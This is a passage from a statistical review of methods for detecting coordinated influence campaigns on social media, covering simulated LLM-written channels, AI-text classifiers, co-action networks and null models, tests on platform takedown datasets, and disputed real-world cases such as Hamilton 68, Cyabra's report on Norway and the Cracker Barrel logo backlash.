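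The experiment does not show how large this effect is on any real platform, because it replaced nearly every organic channel with output from one model, Qwen2.5-72B. The simulated channels had no memory beyond a short feed and their eight examples. People use different models, give them their own facts and opinions, and edit the results. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) gives another reason not to treat simulated users as stand-ins for real ones. When models played 1,511 Serbian participants and predicted whether each would like or dislike a post, the correlation with the real answers was 0.29, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary text classifier.

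The share of AI-written text also matters, and the simulation covers only the extreme case. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, sharing patterns, and spreaders of multimodal AI-generated content on X*, classed about 1.4% of texts about the 2024 US presidential election as AI-generated. The share may well be higher now, but TeleTwin doesn't show what happens at 5% or 30%. A useful follow-up would replace the real channels a few at a time and record when detection starts to fail. Platforms and researchers could also track the median similarity score of ordinary channels monthly, which would give some warning if those channels were becoming more uniform.

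A researcher who tested a detector only in the simulation would have concluded that matching by meaning is useless, although it works very well on loud campaigns in real data. A simulated background with too much variety could instead make the method look better than it is. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that researchers routinely report how similar their simulated channels are to one another.

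### When organic channels pick up the story

A campaign planted in a fixed archive cannot persuade anyone, because the real posts were written before it existed. Persuasion was possible in the simulation, where Antonakaki and Ioannidis put each campaign channel into the feeds of five organic channels and looked for original posts that repeated the narrative within a day.

The organic channels rarely forwarded the campaign's posts but did restate them. In two runs of the paraphrased campaign, 15 organic channels published 46 restatements in one run and 31 in the other. In two runs with the vaguer narrative and borrowed voices, 10 channels published 50 restatements in one run, and 12 channels published 24 in the other. When no organic channel could see the campaign, none repeated its narrative.

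In each run of the paraphrased campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 11 of these 15 persuaded channels. It flagged 64 to 66 of the 120 organic channels overall, so a random group of 15 would include about 8 flagged channels, and would include 11 or more about one time in ten. Getting the same count in a second run strengthens the evidence a little. It makes sense that persuasion would cause false alarms, because repeating a story makes a channel's posts more similar to the campaign's, but the simulation is weak evidence for how often this happens.

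Whether such a flag is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the flooded town, a resident who repeats the story after reading the contractor's posts belongs in the cluster for the theft narrative, but not on a list of the contractor's accounts.

To tell a persuaded resident from a campaign member, Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using account history, changes in a channel's position in the network and the direction of influence. If a resident first posted on the subject a day after a campaign channel appeared in their feed, the timing fits persuasion better than membership. Such records are easier to collect in a simulation than on a platform, where researchers seldom know what anyone has read.

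### Looking for AI-written campaigns

TeleTwin's detectors do not check whether a machine wrote a post, whereas the system in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) starts by doing so. Grimme used GPT to write messages, embedded them in real data streams and compared several methods of recognising them. RoBERTa, a language model that researchers can train to sort texts into categories, performed best. The system then combined RoBERTa's classifications by user, time and topic to look for "micro-campaigns" of AI-written messages, and it found clear patterns in the planted campaigns.

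Combining verdicts helps because a campaign concentrates its messages. Suppose 500 people post about a topic in an hour and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of human posts, or about 10, give or take 3. If a campaign adds 40 AI-written posts and the classifier recognises 80% of those, the total rises to about 42, far more than chance would produce. A campaign that adds only four posts raises the total to about 13, which is within normal variation.

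*Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same research group, reported that unreliable classifiers can still reveal a campaign if it spreads a large amount of artificial content at the same time. Volume also mattered in TeleTwin, although its detectors used different signals.

The arithmetic holds only if the classifier's errors are independent, and they often won't be. The classifier may repeatedly and wrongly flag someone who writes in a formal, formulaic style. Combining verdicts by user would then turn those errors into a confident accusation. Combining verdicts by topic has a similar weakness if supporters of a policy all paste text from the same press release.

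### How far the election finding holds

Grimme applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found signs of growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, time windows and new topics. This test used no planted posts, so there was no list of AI-written messages to check the results against. The finding therefore depends on how often the classifier mislabels ordinary election posts.

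Chen and colleagues' estimate of 1.4%, which comes from a separate study, shows how sensitive such results are when AI-written text is rare. Suppose a classifier flags 1.4% of posts and recognises 80% of the AI-written ones. What the flags mean then depends on how many human posts it wrongly flags:

| Human posts wrongly flagged | Actual share of AI-written posts | Flagged posts that are AI-written |
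|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 1.1% | 65% |
| 1.0% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 1.4% | 0% | 0% |

If a classifier were right about 99% of human posts, most of its flags here would still be wrong. Current detectors may do considerably better than 99%. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis by Jaeho Lee which, according to its title, found that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text imitating real authors. However, short social media posts are harder to classify than long texts, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis consider detectors' reliability on short posts in several languages limited.

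Classifier errors distort the trend in flagged posts less than the level. If the classifier wrongly flags the same 1% of human posts every month, those errors can't produce a rise. An increase in flagged posts from 1.2% to 1.6% would understate the change, because the actual AI-written share would have tripled from about 0.25% to 0.76%. But the error rate may change as an election approaches, because more people repeat slogans and paste campaign material, which a classifier may be more likely to flag. If the error rate on human posts rose from 1% to 1.4%, the flagged share would also rise from 1.2% to about 1.6%, with no change in AI use.

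Even a correct finding that AI-written posts increased would not show who was behind them. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, drawing on a *New York Times* report, describes both Republican and Democratic campaigns using AI for tasks from vetting opponents to targeting voters. Text from a candidate's office could be just as artificial as text from an undeclared network of fake accounts. Chen and colleagues found that about 3% of the accounts spreading AI-generated text were responsible for 80% of it. This concentration makes it more promising to combine posts by user, but it would also appear if a few enthusiasts used a chatbot to write all their posts. A classifier that detects AI-generated text would also miss a campaign that people write by hand.

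Election posts from 2016 would be a useful check on the trend. Nearly all of them were written before language models could write convincing posts, so almost every flag would be a false alarm. If flags also became more common in the last weeks before that election, a similar rise in 2024 would be poor evidence of growing AI use.

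## Tests on known operations and the statistical limits of detection

Planted campaigns have an exact membership list, but researchers wrote them. Platforms sometimes publish the nearest equivalent for real campaigns, a data set of accounts they removed for taking part in what they call information operations. According to Twitter's *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed*, the company had released 37 such data sets by December 2021 and attributed them to 17 countries.

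These releases contain only the removed accounts, so a test also needs ordinary accounts for comparison. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) includes about 303,000 of these control accounts across 26 operations, chosen because they had used the same hashtags on the same dates as each operation.

Most tests on these data ignore the meaning of posts and look at what the accounts do.

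### Linking accounts that act alike

The usual method builds a co-action network, which links two accounts if they act on the same item within a set time, for example by reposting the same post. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) described a general version that works with many kinds of shared trace, including images and hashtag sequences. They used it to find networks of Twitter accounts in settings as different as the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency manipulation.

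In the flooded town, suppose three accounts repost attacks on the charity at these times:

| Account | Generator post | Blanket post | Car post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:02 | 9:30 | 11:05 |
| B | 9:06 | 9:33 | 11:10 |
| C | 9:50 | – | 16:20 |

If the software divides the day into 15-minute windows, A and B share three reposts and C shares none with either. With one-hour windows, C shares the generator post with both A and B. With a one-day window, C shares two posts with each of them and begins to look like a member of the group, although C may be a resident who checks the news twice a day.

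In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested time windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 known operations. Short windows caught tightly synchronised accounts but missed slower ones, while long windows also linked people who had independently reposted something popular. Overlapping the windows, so that a boundary would not separate reposts at 9:59 and 10:01, did not consistently improve the results. Researchers can look for the best length only when they already know an operation's members, so an analyst looking for a new operation has to guess.

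### Why the search always finds a group

A community detection algorithm divides any network, even a random one, into densely linked groups. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues acknowledge in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* that their own method has this problem and always assigns genuine accounts to some community.

Chance produces tight groups because there are many possible groups. Suppose 1,000 accounts act independently and each pair has a 1% chance of a link. The chance that three particular accounts are all linked is one in a million, but 1,000 accounts can form about 166 million trios, so on average about 166 trios will be fully linked. A fully linked group of four would be much more surprising, since the expected number is 0.04. The size of a group therefore matters as much as how tightly its members are linked.

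Keeping only the strongest links between accounts does not establish coordination, because some links will be the strongest even when nobody is coordinating. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, compared accounts by the hashtags, web addresses, words, images and reposted accounts they shared, and kept the most similar 0.001% of pairs. With 49,333 accounts, this cutoff allows about 12,000 links for each kind of similarity.

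The researchers found 11 groups, with 541 accounts in total, that they considered likely to be coordinated. Of 191 heavily amplified posts from these groups, 12 were misleading, and all 12 came from three groups. The other groups mostly shared advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. Some of these could be organised campaigns with honest messages, and others could be people who repost the same few accounts because they care about the same cause.

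### Deciding what chance looks like

Iannucci and colleagues test each pair of accounts against a null model of uncoordinated behaviour. Their software keeps who acted on which item but redraws the times at random. It then checks how often the random times are as close together as the real ones.

Suppose two accounts repost the same post four minutes apart, and 4 of 100 random versions put them at least that close together. The p-value is (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.05. If the same thing happens with a second post, Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, gives about 0.017 for the two together. The software turns the combined p-value into a score:

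$$Y = -\ln p - 1$$

Here the score is about 3.1. Independent pairs score 0 on average if the null model is right. Unlike a fixed time window, this test does not require choosing in advance how many minutes count as close.

The difficulty is deciding how to draw the random times. Iannucci and colleagues compared four null models:

| What the null model preserves | Independent behaviour that can still look coordinated |
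|---|---|
| The period in which anyone performed this kind of action | Accounts that were active in the same month |
| Each account's own active period | People who both post at breakfast |
| Each account's dates and usual hours | People who react to the same news story |
| The times at which each item was popular | People with similar daily habits |

When hundreds of residents share the local paper's generator story within the hour, tests using the first three null models can flag this as synchrony. The fourth model accounts for the story's popularity, but it can also miss a real campaign because a burst of reposts from paid accounts counts toward that popularity. None of the four accounts for both daily habits and popular items.

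The fourth model also has a practical weakness. The data contain only a sample of ordinary users, so many posts have just two recorded reposters. For these posts, the model can draw only from those two accounts' repost times, so the random gap is never longer than the real one, and the p-value is 1 even if the accounts reposted within a second of each other.

### How strong a signal has to be

The signal strength, *μ*, is the average score of the pairs inside the coordinating group. It is 0 if the group's pairs look no more synchronised than independent ones. Iannucci and colleagues used *μ*, the number of accounts *n* and the size of the group *k* to work out when anyone could detect the group.

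Detection is impossible below

$$\mu_{\text{impossible}} = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n/k)}{k-1}},\ \frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{k^2}\right)$$

and easy above

$$\mu_{\text{easy}} = \min\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1},\ \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}\right)$$

Between the two values, detection is hard.

For a coordinating group of 50 among 10,000 accounts, the two terms in the first formula are 0.47 and 5.66, so detection is impossible when the signal is below about 0.47. In the second formula, they are 2.04 and 5.77, so detection is easy when the signal is above about 2.04. Under the distribution that Iannucci and colleagues assume for the group's p-values, a signal of 0.47 means that about 13% of the group's pairs have a p-value below 0.05, compared with 5% of independent pairs. At a signal of 2.04, about 37% of the group's pairs do.

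The two terms in the formula for easy detection come from two fast tests. The first adds up the scores of all pairs and checks whether the total is too high. A group of 50 has 1,225 pairs, so it raises the expected total by 1,225*μ*. Random variation in the total of all 50 million pairs is about 7,071, so the group does not stand out until *μ* reaches about 5.77. The second test uses the largest eigenvalue of the table of scores to detect accounts with high scores among themselves. It works better for small groups because it does not mix their scores with everyone else's.

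An exhaustive search of every possible group of 50 would in theory work above a signal of about 0.66, but there are about 10<sup>135</sup> such groups, too many to check. Between 0.47 and 0.66, no one knows whether any test works.

"Impossible" here means only that for any test, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 0.34. They add up to 1 for a coin toss, so a test in this range might still do better than guessing. "Easy" refers to detecting that a group exists. Finding its members can be harder, especially when the only evidence is that the total of all scores is too high.

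The formulas also show how much the size of the group and the number of accounts matter:

| Accounts | Coordinating group | Impossible below | Easy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 1.11 | 9.09 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.90 | 2.87 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

The contractor's 12 accounts would be easy to find among 10,000 accounts only if they were extremely synchronized. Searching only the 1,000 accounts that posted about the theft would lower the threshold from 9.09 to 2.87, which is a good reason to use narrative monitoring before testing accounts, provided that the clustering keeps the campaign's posts together. The null model also becomes more important in this smaller group, because people who share a narrative tend to react to the same news.

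The derivation assumes that the scores of different pairs are independent and that the group is equally synchronised throughout. Neither assumption is quite true, because a very active account affects the scores of all its pairs, and real operations often have teams that do different jobs. The thresholds are therefore only a guide to which searches are realistic, and an observed signal of 2.1 does not guarantee success.

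### Adding up several kinds of action

A group that reposts the same posts may also use the same hashtags and link to the same websites. If *M* kinds of action are independent and equally strong, adding their scores multiplies the group's signal by *M* but the noise only by √*M*. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises by a factor of √*M*, and every threshold falls by the same factor. With four kinds of action, the threshold for easy detection in the example with 50 accounts falls from 2.04 to 1.02.

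The gain was smaller when Iannucci and colleagues combined seven kinds of action in the 26 known operations. In the typical operation, a pair of accounts had acted on the same items in an average of only 1.34 of the seven ways, so there was usually little to combine. Members of the same operation also acted in different ways. If half of them repost and the other half reply, combining the two kinds of action dilutes the signal from each half.

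Combining different kinds of action made the classification less dependent on the null model. The four null models agreed on whether detection was easy, hard or impossible in 65% of operations for the combined data, compared with 22% of the cases with a single kind of action. But combining never made an operation easy to detect unless it was already easy to detect from a single kind of action under the same null model.

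Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, describe a related trade-off. Software that requires accounts to coordinate in every kind of action finds only the most tightly coordinated ones, while software that accepts any one kind flags many more. The strict rule would miss most members of a campaign whose accounts divide the work among themselves.

### Results on 26 operations

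Iannucci and colleagues analysed 199 cases, each covering either one kind of action or all seven kinds combined in a single operation. They measured the signal from the accounts the platform had labelled as members of the operation, then tested whether several search methods could find those accounts.

The share of easy cases ranged from 36% to 84%, depending on the null model. The table also shows results for a search that was not given the size of the operation. It removed accounts step by step until it reached the densest group it could find.

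| What the null model preserves | Easy cases | Cases with a significantly dense group | Cases where that group matched the operation better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the action type | 168 (84%) | 181 | 127 |
| Account's active period | 162 (81%) | 192 | 143 |
| Account's dates and hours | 107 (54%) | 190 | 112 |
| Item's popularity | 72 (36%) | 184 | 84 |

Every row uses the same posts, but the measured signal, averaged over all cases, was 3.43 in the first row and 0.37 in the last. In the example with 10,000 accounts, a group of 50 would be easy to detect at the first value and impossible to detect at the second. An analyst who reports that a group is "statistically coordinated" therefore needs to say which null model supports the claim.

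The third column shows the risk of false alarms. The search found a group denser than in randomly shuffled data in more than 90% of cases, but it was often the wrong group. With all kinds of action combined, the best-performing search method returned groups in which typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts belonged to the operation. These groups were more synchronised than the operations. The densest group in a network may well be enthusiastic fans or unlabelled spammers.

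Iannucci and colleagues used F1, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well the searches recovered the operations. The best median F1 was 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts, under the null model that preserves each account's active period. An operation with 100 accounts would score 0.62 if the software returned 80 accounts and 56 of them were correct, giving 70% precision and 56% recall. The best of 20 earlier methods had a median F1 of 0.39 on the same operations.

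Both figures are optimistic because they use information an analyst would not have. The new method took the number of labelled accounts as an input. The earlier benchmark scored each method on whichever of its groups best matched the operation, which an analyst would have to pick out from the rest. Results also vary between campaigns. *Unmasking the web of deceit*, which covers operations from six countries, found that the usual ways of filtering such networks did not consistently identify the accounts driving them.

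The theory was most useful for predicting when detection would fail. The median F1 was at most 0.04 in cases classed as hard or impossible, and between 0.39 and 0.48 in easy cases. Analysts can't measure the signal in advance on a live platform because they don't know who the members are. But they can calculate the smallest group that a search could plausibly find, and avoid treating an empty result as proof that no smaller campaign exists.

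### Combining narratives with weak markers

*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) looks for accounts that are slightly suspicious and also push the same narrative. The method is designed for analysts who have the posts on a topic but not each account's full history. The version published in *EPJ Data Science* (2025) adds a comparison with two existing methods and reports much better results than either.

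The method starts with five flags: an unverified profile with no description, an unverified profile with fewer than 100 posts, text that several accounts repeat, unusual posting software, and an average of more than 100 posts a day. Many innocent users have one of these, so a single flag is weak evidence.

The software uses hashtags as a proxy for narratives. It looks for hashtags with an unusually high share of flagged accounts and gives more weight to larger samples. For example, 100 flagged accounts out of 200 is much stronger evidence than 1 out of 2, although both rates are 50%. The software keeps the 40 most suspicious hashtags.

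A Bayesian model then assumes that every account belongs to one of four hidden groups, a large one for ordinary users and three small ones that may be coordinating. Each group has its own typical rates of flags and hashtags. The software estimates these rates and the accounts' memberships together, without information about which accounts the platform removed.

A simplified calculation shows why the combination helps. In one of the Chinese operations, 98% of the operation's accounts had a profile without a description, compared with 21% of other accounts, and 93% used the hashtag "#xinjiang", compared with 12%. Suppose 0.3% of all accounts belong to the operation and the two traits are independent within each group. An account with an empty profile then has a 1.4% chance of belonging, and an account that uses the hashtag has a 2.3% chance. For an account with both, the odds are

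$$\frac{0.003}{0.997} \times \frac{0.98}{0.21} \times \frac{0.93}{0.12} \approx 0.109$$

which is a probability of about 10%. Further flags and hashtags can raise it much higher.

Smith and colleagues tested the method on four topics containing five known operations. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall:

| Topic and country behind the operation | Operation's share of accounts | Flags alone | Narratives alone | Both | Gain over random flagging |
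|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang (China) | 0.30% | 41% | 17% | 90% | about 300 times |
| Hong Kong (China) | 0.21% | 13% | 13% | 63% | about 300 times |
| US presidential debates (Iran) | 0.053% | 1% | 25% | 31% | about 580 times |
| Black Lives Matter (Russia) | 0.17% | 0.55% | 8.3% | 13% | about 76 times |

The gains of 76 to 580 times are relative to flagging accounts at random, which gives a precision equal to the operation's share of accounts. The largest gain corresponds to an average precision of only 31%. Combining the two signals was 1.3 to 4.8 times as precise as using the better one alone.

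For Black Lives Matter, the average precision of 13% means about seven of every eight flagged accounts were not on the platform's list. If precision were 13% when the software had found half of the 121 operation accounts, the analyst would have about 465 accounts to check, compared with about 35,000 if accounts were picked at random.

Choosing the suspicious hashtags was essential. When Smith and colleagues used the most frequent hashtags instead, the average precision for Xinjiang fell from 90% to 1.5%. Weak evidence also limited the results. For the debates and Black Lives Matter, even a version of the model given the members' identities during training reached only 49%.

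Part of the measured success may come from how Smith and colleagues built the test. For the debates, ordinary posts had to contain "Biden" or "Trump" as well as both "with" and "had", but the operation's posts needed only one of the names. The collection therefore had about 98 posts per operation account and fewer than 1.4 per ordinary account, so the software had much more evidence about the accounts it was supposed to find.

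Hashtags are also a crude substitute for narratives. A campaign that avoids them would be hard for this version to find, and opposing sides can use the same hashtag to argue with each other. Smith and colleagues say better methods of identifying narratives could replace the hashtags. Clusters labelled by a language model would be an obvious candidate, but clustering errors would then affect which accounts are accused.

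### When control accounts changed the answer

*Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of Twitter's releases, seemed to show that governments were running operations together. It reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states, with case studies of Cuba and Venezuela and of Russia and Iran.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked whether ordinary accounts discussing the same subjects showed similar connections. They used the control accounts for the 26 operations and looked at replies, reposts and five kinds of similarity between accounts. For replies and reposts, they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

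$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{t} \times \frac{s}{p}$$

Here *s* is the number of times the account replied to or reposted the other country's accounts, *t* is its total number of replies or reposts, and *p* is the number of original posts from the other country. An account that makes 10 reposts, 2 of them from a country with 100 posts, scores 0.004. An account that makes 1,000 reposts, 20 of them from a country with 10,000 posts, scores 0.00004, although it made ten times as many reposts from the other country.

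Pantè and colleagues then tested whether scores were higher among operation accounts than among control accounts. When they only added up the interactions between countries, the operations from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed related to Qatar's. But when they compared these interactions with those of the control accounts, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. None of the 197 comparisons was statistically significant.

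This is strong evidence against treating contact between operations as proof of cooperation, since operation accounts repost one another across borders just as other people discussing the same conflict do. It is weaker evidence that states never cooperate, because the test compares whole sets of accounts. If 10 of Russia's 3,918 operation accounts worked closely with 10 Iranian ones, the overall distribution would barely change.

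The control accounts may also have been too strict a baseline. Pantè and colleagues list only nine of 197 comparisons in which the operations tended towards more contact or similarity than the controls. If the two kinds of account behaved alike, roughly half should have. The controls therefore seem to have been more connected across countries than the operations, perhaps because popular international hashtags brought in especially active users. Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that choosing controls by hashtag can produce conversations that are too broad or too narrow.

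### What takedown lists leave out

A platform can only list the campaigns it has caught, so tests on these lists favour detectors that look for the same traces as the platform. Suppose a campaign has 100 accounts and the platform removes 50 of them. A detector flags 40 of the removed accounts, 10 members that the platform missed and 10 innocent accounts. Measured against the platform's list, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. Measured against the whole campaign, its recall is 50% and its precision is 83%. Testing against the list overstates the detector's recall and understates its precision, because the 50 members that the platform missed are left out of the recall calculation and the 10 of them that the detector found are counted as false alarms.

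Iannucci and colleagues found a sign of this bias. The crudest null models fitted ordinary accounts poorly but recovered the operations best, which suggests that their operators were not trying to hide among normal posting patterns. Campaigns that hide better may be missing from the data.

The way researchers collected the controls could also explain the result. Seckin and colleagues had the full history of each operation account, but at most 100 posts from each control account on the selected dates. If two accounts' recorded activity covers one day, random timing would put one repost from each within ten minutes of each other about 1.4% of the time. If it covers three years, the figure is about 0.001%. A null model based on active periods can therefore separate operation accounts from controls partly because the researchers had more of the operation accounts' history.

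Some control accounts may also be coordinating. Seckin and colleagues give the example of an operation that used the hashtag "#crypto", which would bring cryptocurrency spammers into the control group. If a detector correctly identified those spammers as coordinated, the test would count them as false positives.

The platform's labels can also be wrong. In February 2019, Twitter removed 228 accounts from its data on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for running fake accounts. It had come to believe that a network in Venezuela ran them. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that the change invalidated central parts of an earlier Bloomberg article about the Russian operation. Twitter also released 418 accounts that mostly seemed to come from Russia and behaved like the agency's, but said it could not be sure the agency ran them. Such mistakes matter most for claims about who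 ran a campaign. The Venezuelan accounts could still be a fair test of whether software can detect coordination.

Deleted posts further limit the evidence. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) started with 944 accounts that Reddit had linked to the agency, but could recover posts from only 146, of which 96 had enough material to analyse. Accounts that posted a lot were more likely to remain in the sample, so the results provide little evidence about those that posted rarely.

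High scores on a single operation therefore call for caution. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) trained software to recognise 99 of these Reddit accounts from their sequences of actions, such as starting threads or replying. It reached a median F1 of 94.9%, averaged over the operation's accounts and ordinary ones. But it learned from other accounts in the same operation, and half of the 99 mostly started new threads. An organisation with different habits could be much harder to recognise.

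Most of the labelled operations are also old. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared data from 2016 and 2024 and found that the timing of posts had changed. In 2016, accounts often posted at the same moment about unrelated subjects, but almost never within the same narrative. In 2024, 62.5% of posts coincided with another post in the same narrative. If other recent campaigns follow this pattern, a detector tuned on older data could miss them because it looks for synchrony across subjects. An analyst would do better to test the timing of posts within each narrative, using a null model that allows for people reacting to the same news.

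## Monitoring in use, with reported false alarms and missed campaigns

Most public evidence about monitoring errors in daily use comes from disputes in which an account flagged as fake turns out to belong to a real person, or a campaign is discovered after the vote it was meant to influence. These cases help explain how errors happen, but they don't show how common errors are.

### A newsroom tool and a government service

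Arbiter, the SimPPL tool that newsrooms began testing in 2026, starts from a journalist's question. It finds search terms, collects matching public posts and groups them, and the journalist interprets the results. According to GIJN, the posts come from platforms' official interfaces, academic data sets and companies that scrape websites. Arbiter's users include the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the Argentine fact-checkers Chequeado and the Philippine news site Rappler.

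Abu-Fadel describes an early test in which Duuya Baatar, co-founder of the Mongolian media organisation Nest Center, asked Arbiter about a Supreme Court ruling that had struck down a law against spreading "false information". Arbiter found posts from several small Facebook accounts suggesting that lawmakers could replace the law with provisions on libel and defamation. Baatar dismissed the idea, but weeks later parliament announced a working group on those issues.

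This is a good example of early warning, since a filter that kept only popular posts would probably have removed these. But the posts contained a correct prediction about a law, and nothing suggests that a campaign was behind them. To judge the tool, a newsroom would also need to know how many other predictions from small accounts turned out to be wrong, and Abu-Fadel reports no error rate.

VIGINUM, the French government's service for monitoring foreign digital interference, publishes its conclusions about whole operations. Its report on Romania's 2024 presidential election (VIGINUM, 2025) describes how accounts artificially promoted content on TikTok and how organisers used influencers. It also considers whether France could face the same methods. Outsiders can check the reasoning in such a report, but they can't derive an error rate from it, because it covers a case that VIGINUM judged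 to be real and omits the suspicions that VIGINUM dropped.

### Hamilton 68 and its list of accounts

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, hosted the Hamilton 68 dashboard from August 2017 to December 2018. The dashboard followed a changing list of more than 600 Twitter accounts and showed the hashtags, phrases and websites they used most, but it didn't cluster posts by meaning.

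The team first identified networks that engaged with content from Russian media and influence operations. An algorithm then picked the most influential accounts in those networks, and the team did not check each one. The data could support a modest inference about which themes were popular in a network that often spread pro-Kremlin content. But journalists and politicians frequently made the much stronger claim that Russian bots were behind a hashtag.

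The dashboard couldn't support that claim because it counted hashtags only among the listed accounts. If many Twitter users are discussing a mass shooting, 600 politically active accounts will probably discuss it too. An analyst would need to compare the listed accounts' use of a hashtag with its use by similar accounts outside the network and with its total use.

Twitter obtained the list and had doubts about it. In January 2018 Yoel Roth, who worked on trust and safety there, wrote that real people had been "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse". According to the Minster Community Post, he recommended giving the Alliance an ultimatum that Twitter would release the list if the Alliance didn't. Others at Twitter worried about confronting a politically connected organisation.

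The journalist Matt Taibbi published the emails in January 2023 and wrote that the list consisted mostly of ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons. One was Dave Shestokas, a lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution. He found his inclusion "incredible", according to the Daily Dot. In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, Taibbi called the dashboard one of the great media frauds of all time.

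The Alliance replied that it had never described all the accounts as Russian or as bots. In its published guidance, it had described some as automated, some as trolls and some as real users, many of them outside Russia. It also said that some of the supposedly ordinary people had contributed to the Russian state outlet RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often retweeted. The team had corrected reporters, including some who wrongly reported that a hashtag supporting the television host Laura Ingraham had Russian origins. It kept the names private to protect people from harassment.

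The Alliance's guidance warned against the claim that critics attribute to the Alliance, and its selection rule allowed sincere Americans to be included. But the rule could not distinguish a foreign agent from a citizen with similar views. Keeping the list secret protected the people on it from public accusation, but it also prevented them from objecting and outsiders from checking the results.

Both sides could overstate their case in the dispute over #releasethememo, a hashtag demanding publication of a congressional memo about the FBI. The Alliance points to more than 5,000 mentions by accounts that Twitter later linked to foreign information operations, which refutes the claim that there was no foreign engagement. But the Alliance itself judged at the time that Russian-linked accounts probably made up a "very, very small percentage" of the total, so the mentions don't show that Russia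 drove the hashtag.

The successor, Hamilton 2.0, follows only openly attributable accounts. This greatly reduces the risk of mistaking a private citizen for a state account, but it also prevents the dashboard from detecting covert state accounts.

### Real people among the "fake profiles"

In August 2025 the Israeli company Cyabra reported that 269 fake profiles on X were attacking Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, in a coordinated attempt to influence the upcoming general election. It said that more than a third of the profiles spreading a negative image of Støre were fake, which implies a total of at most about 800 such profiles.

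The report included 12 anonymised examples, but the images linked to the original posts. The Norwegian fact-checking organisation Faktisk.no followed the links and found that at least four of the accounts were authentic, as it reported in *Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM*. Chris Vonholm, whose account showed his full name and picture, confirmed that he had called Støre a "pathetic little man". Another user, "Martin", gave no surname, but reporters found his address within an hour by comparing his photographs with maps and satellite images. He also confirmed writing his post.

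Cyabra chose the 12 examples, and a company would normally choose convincing ones. Even if they were a random sample, four errors would be compatible with anything from 10% to 65% of the flagged profiles being real. Faktisk.no established only that at least four of the examples were authentic, so the other eight are not confirmed fakes.

Cyabra did not respond to Faktisk.no's request for the full list or its repeated questions about the company's checks. Vonholm suspected that the software had reacted to the political tone of his comment. Nobody outside the company can tell whether he was right without knowing the method.

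Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, said that false positives are common in large analyses and that checking a single profile often takes manual work. For example, he said, flagging accounts that post more than 50 messages a day would catch many ordinary people, while a limit of 1,000 would miss bots that imitate people.

### How many bots were angry about a logo?

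Nine days after the Norwegian report, Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain, dropped the figure of a man leaning on a barrel from its logo. It restored the old logo about a week later, after an angry reaction on social media and a fall in its share price. Several companies then estimated how much of the reaction was fake:

| Source | What it measured | Period | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
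| PeakMetrics | Sample of 52,000 posts on X | First 24 hours | 44.5% |
| PeakMetrics | Posts about a boycott in that sample | First 24 hours | 49% |
| PeakMetrics | More than two million posts | 19 August to 5 September | About 24% |
| Cyabra | Profiles discussing the logo | Not specified | 21% |
| Consultants hired by Cracker Barrel | Online activity criticising the company | Days after the announcement | 32% to 37% |

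The consultants' figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that investingLive (2025) summarised. The figures measure different things, so they don't independently confirm one another. A small share of profiles can produce a large share of posts.

PeakMetrics, a monitoring company, inferred from its data that automation had inflated a real controversy. It said activist and meme accounts run by people had been among the first to attack the logo, and that bots "did not originate the dissatisfaction". It found no evidence of foreign state involvement.

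Media coverage made stronger claims than PeakMetrics had. Gizmodo ran the headline *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*. Carter (2025), in *The Scoop*, wrote that about half of the outcry was fake. A trade article reposted by the blog MultiCultClassics (2025) quoted a data analyst who said that bots "essentially lit the match", contradicting PeakMetrics' finding about who started the outcry. PeakMetrics had encouraged some of these claims by writing that bots "manufactured" the scale of the reaction.

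PeakMetrics flagged 44.5% of posts as automated, but its account gives no error rate, so the true share could be higher or lower. If its scoring caught 80% of automated posts and wrongly flagged 30% of human ones, the true share would be 29%, and nearly half of the flags would be wrong. If it caught the same 80% but wrongly flagged 10% of human posts, the true share would be 49%.

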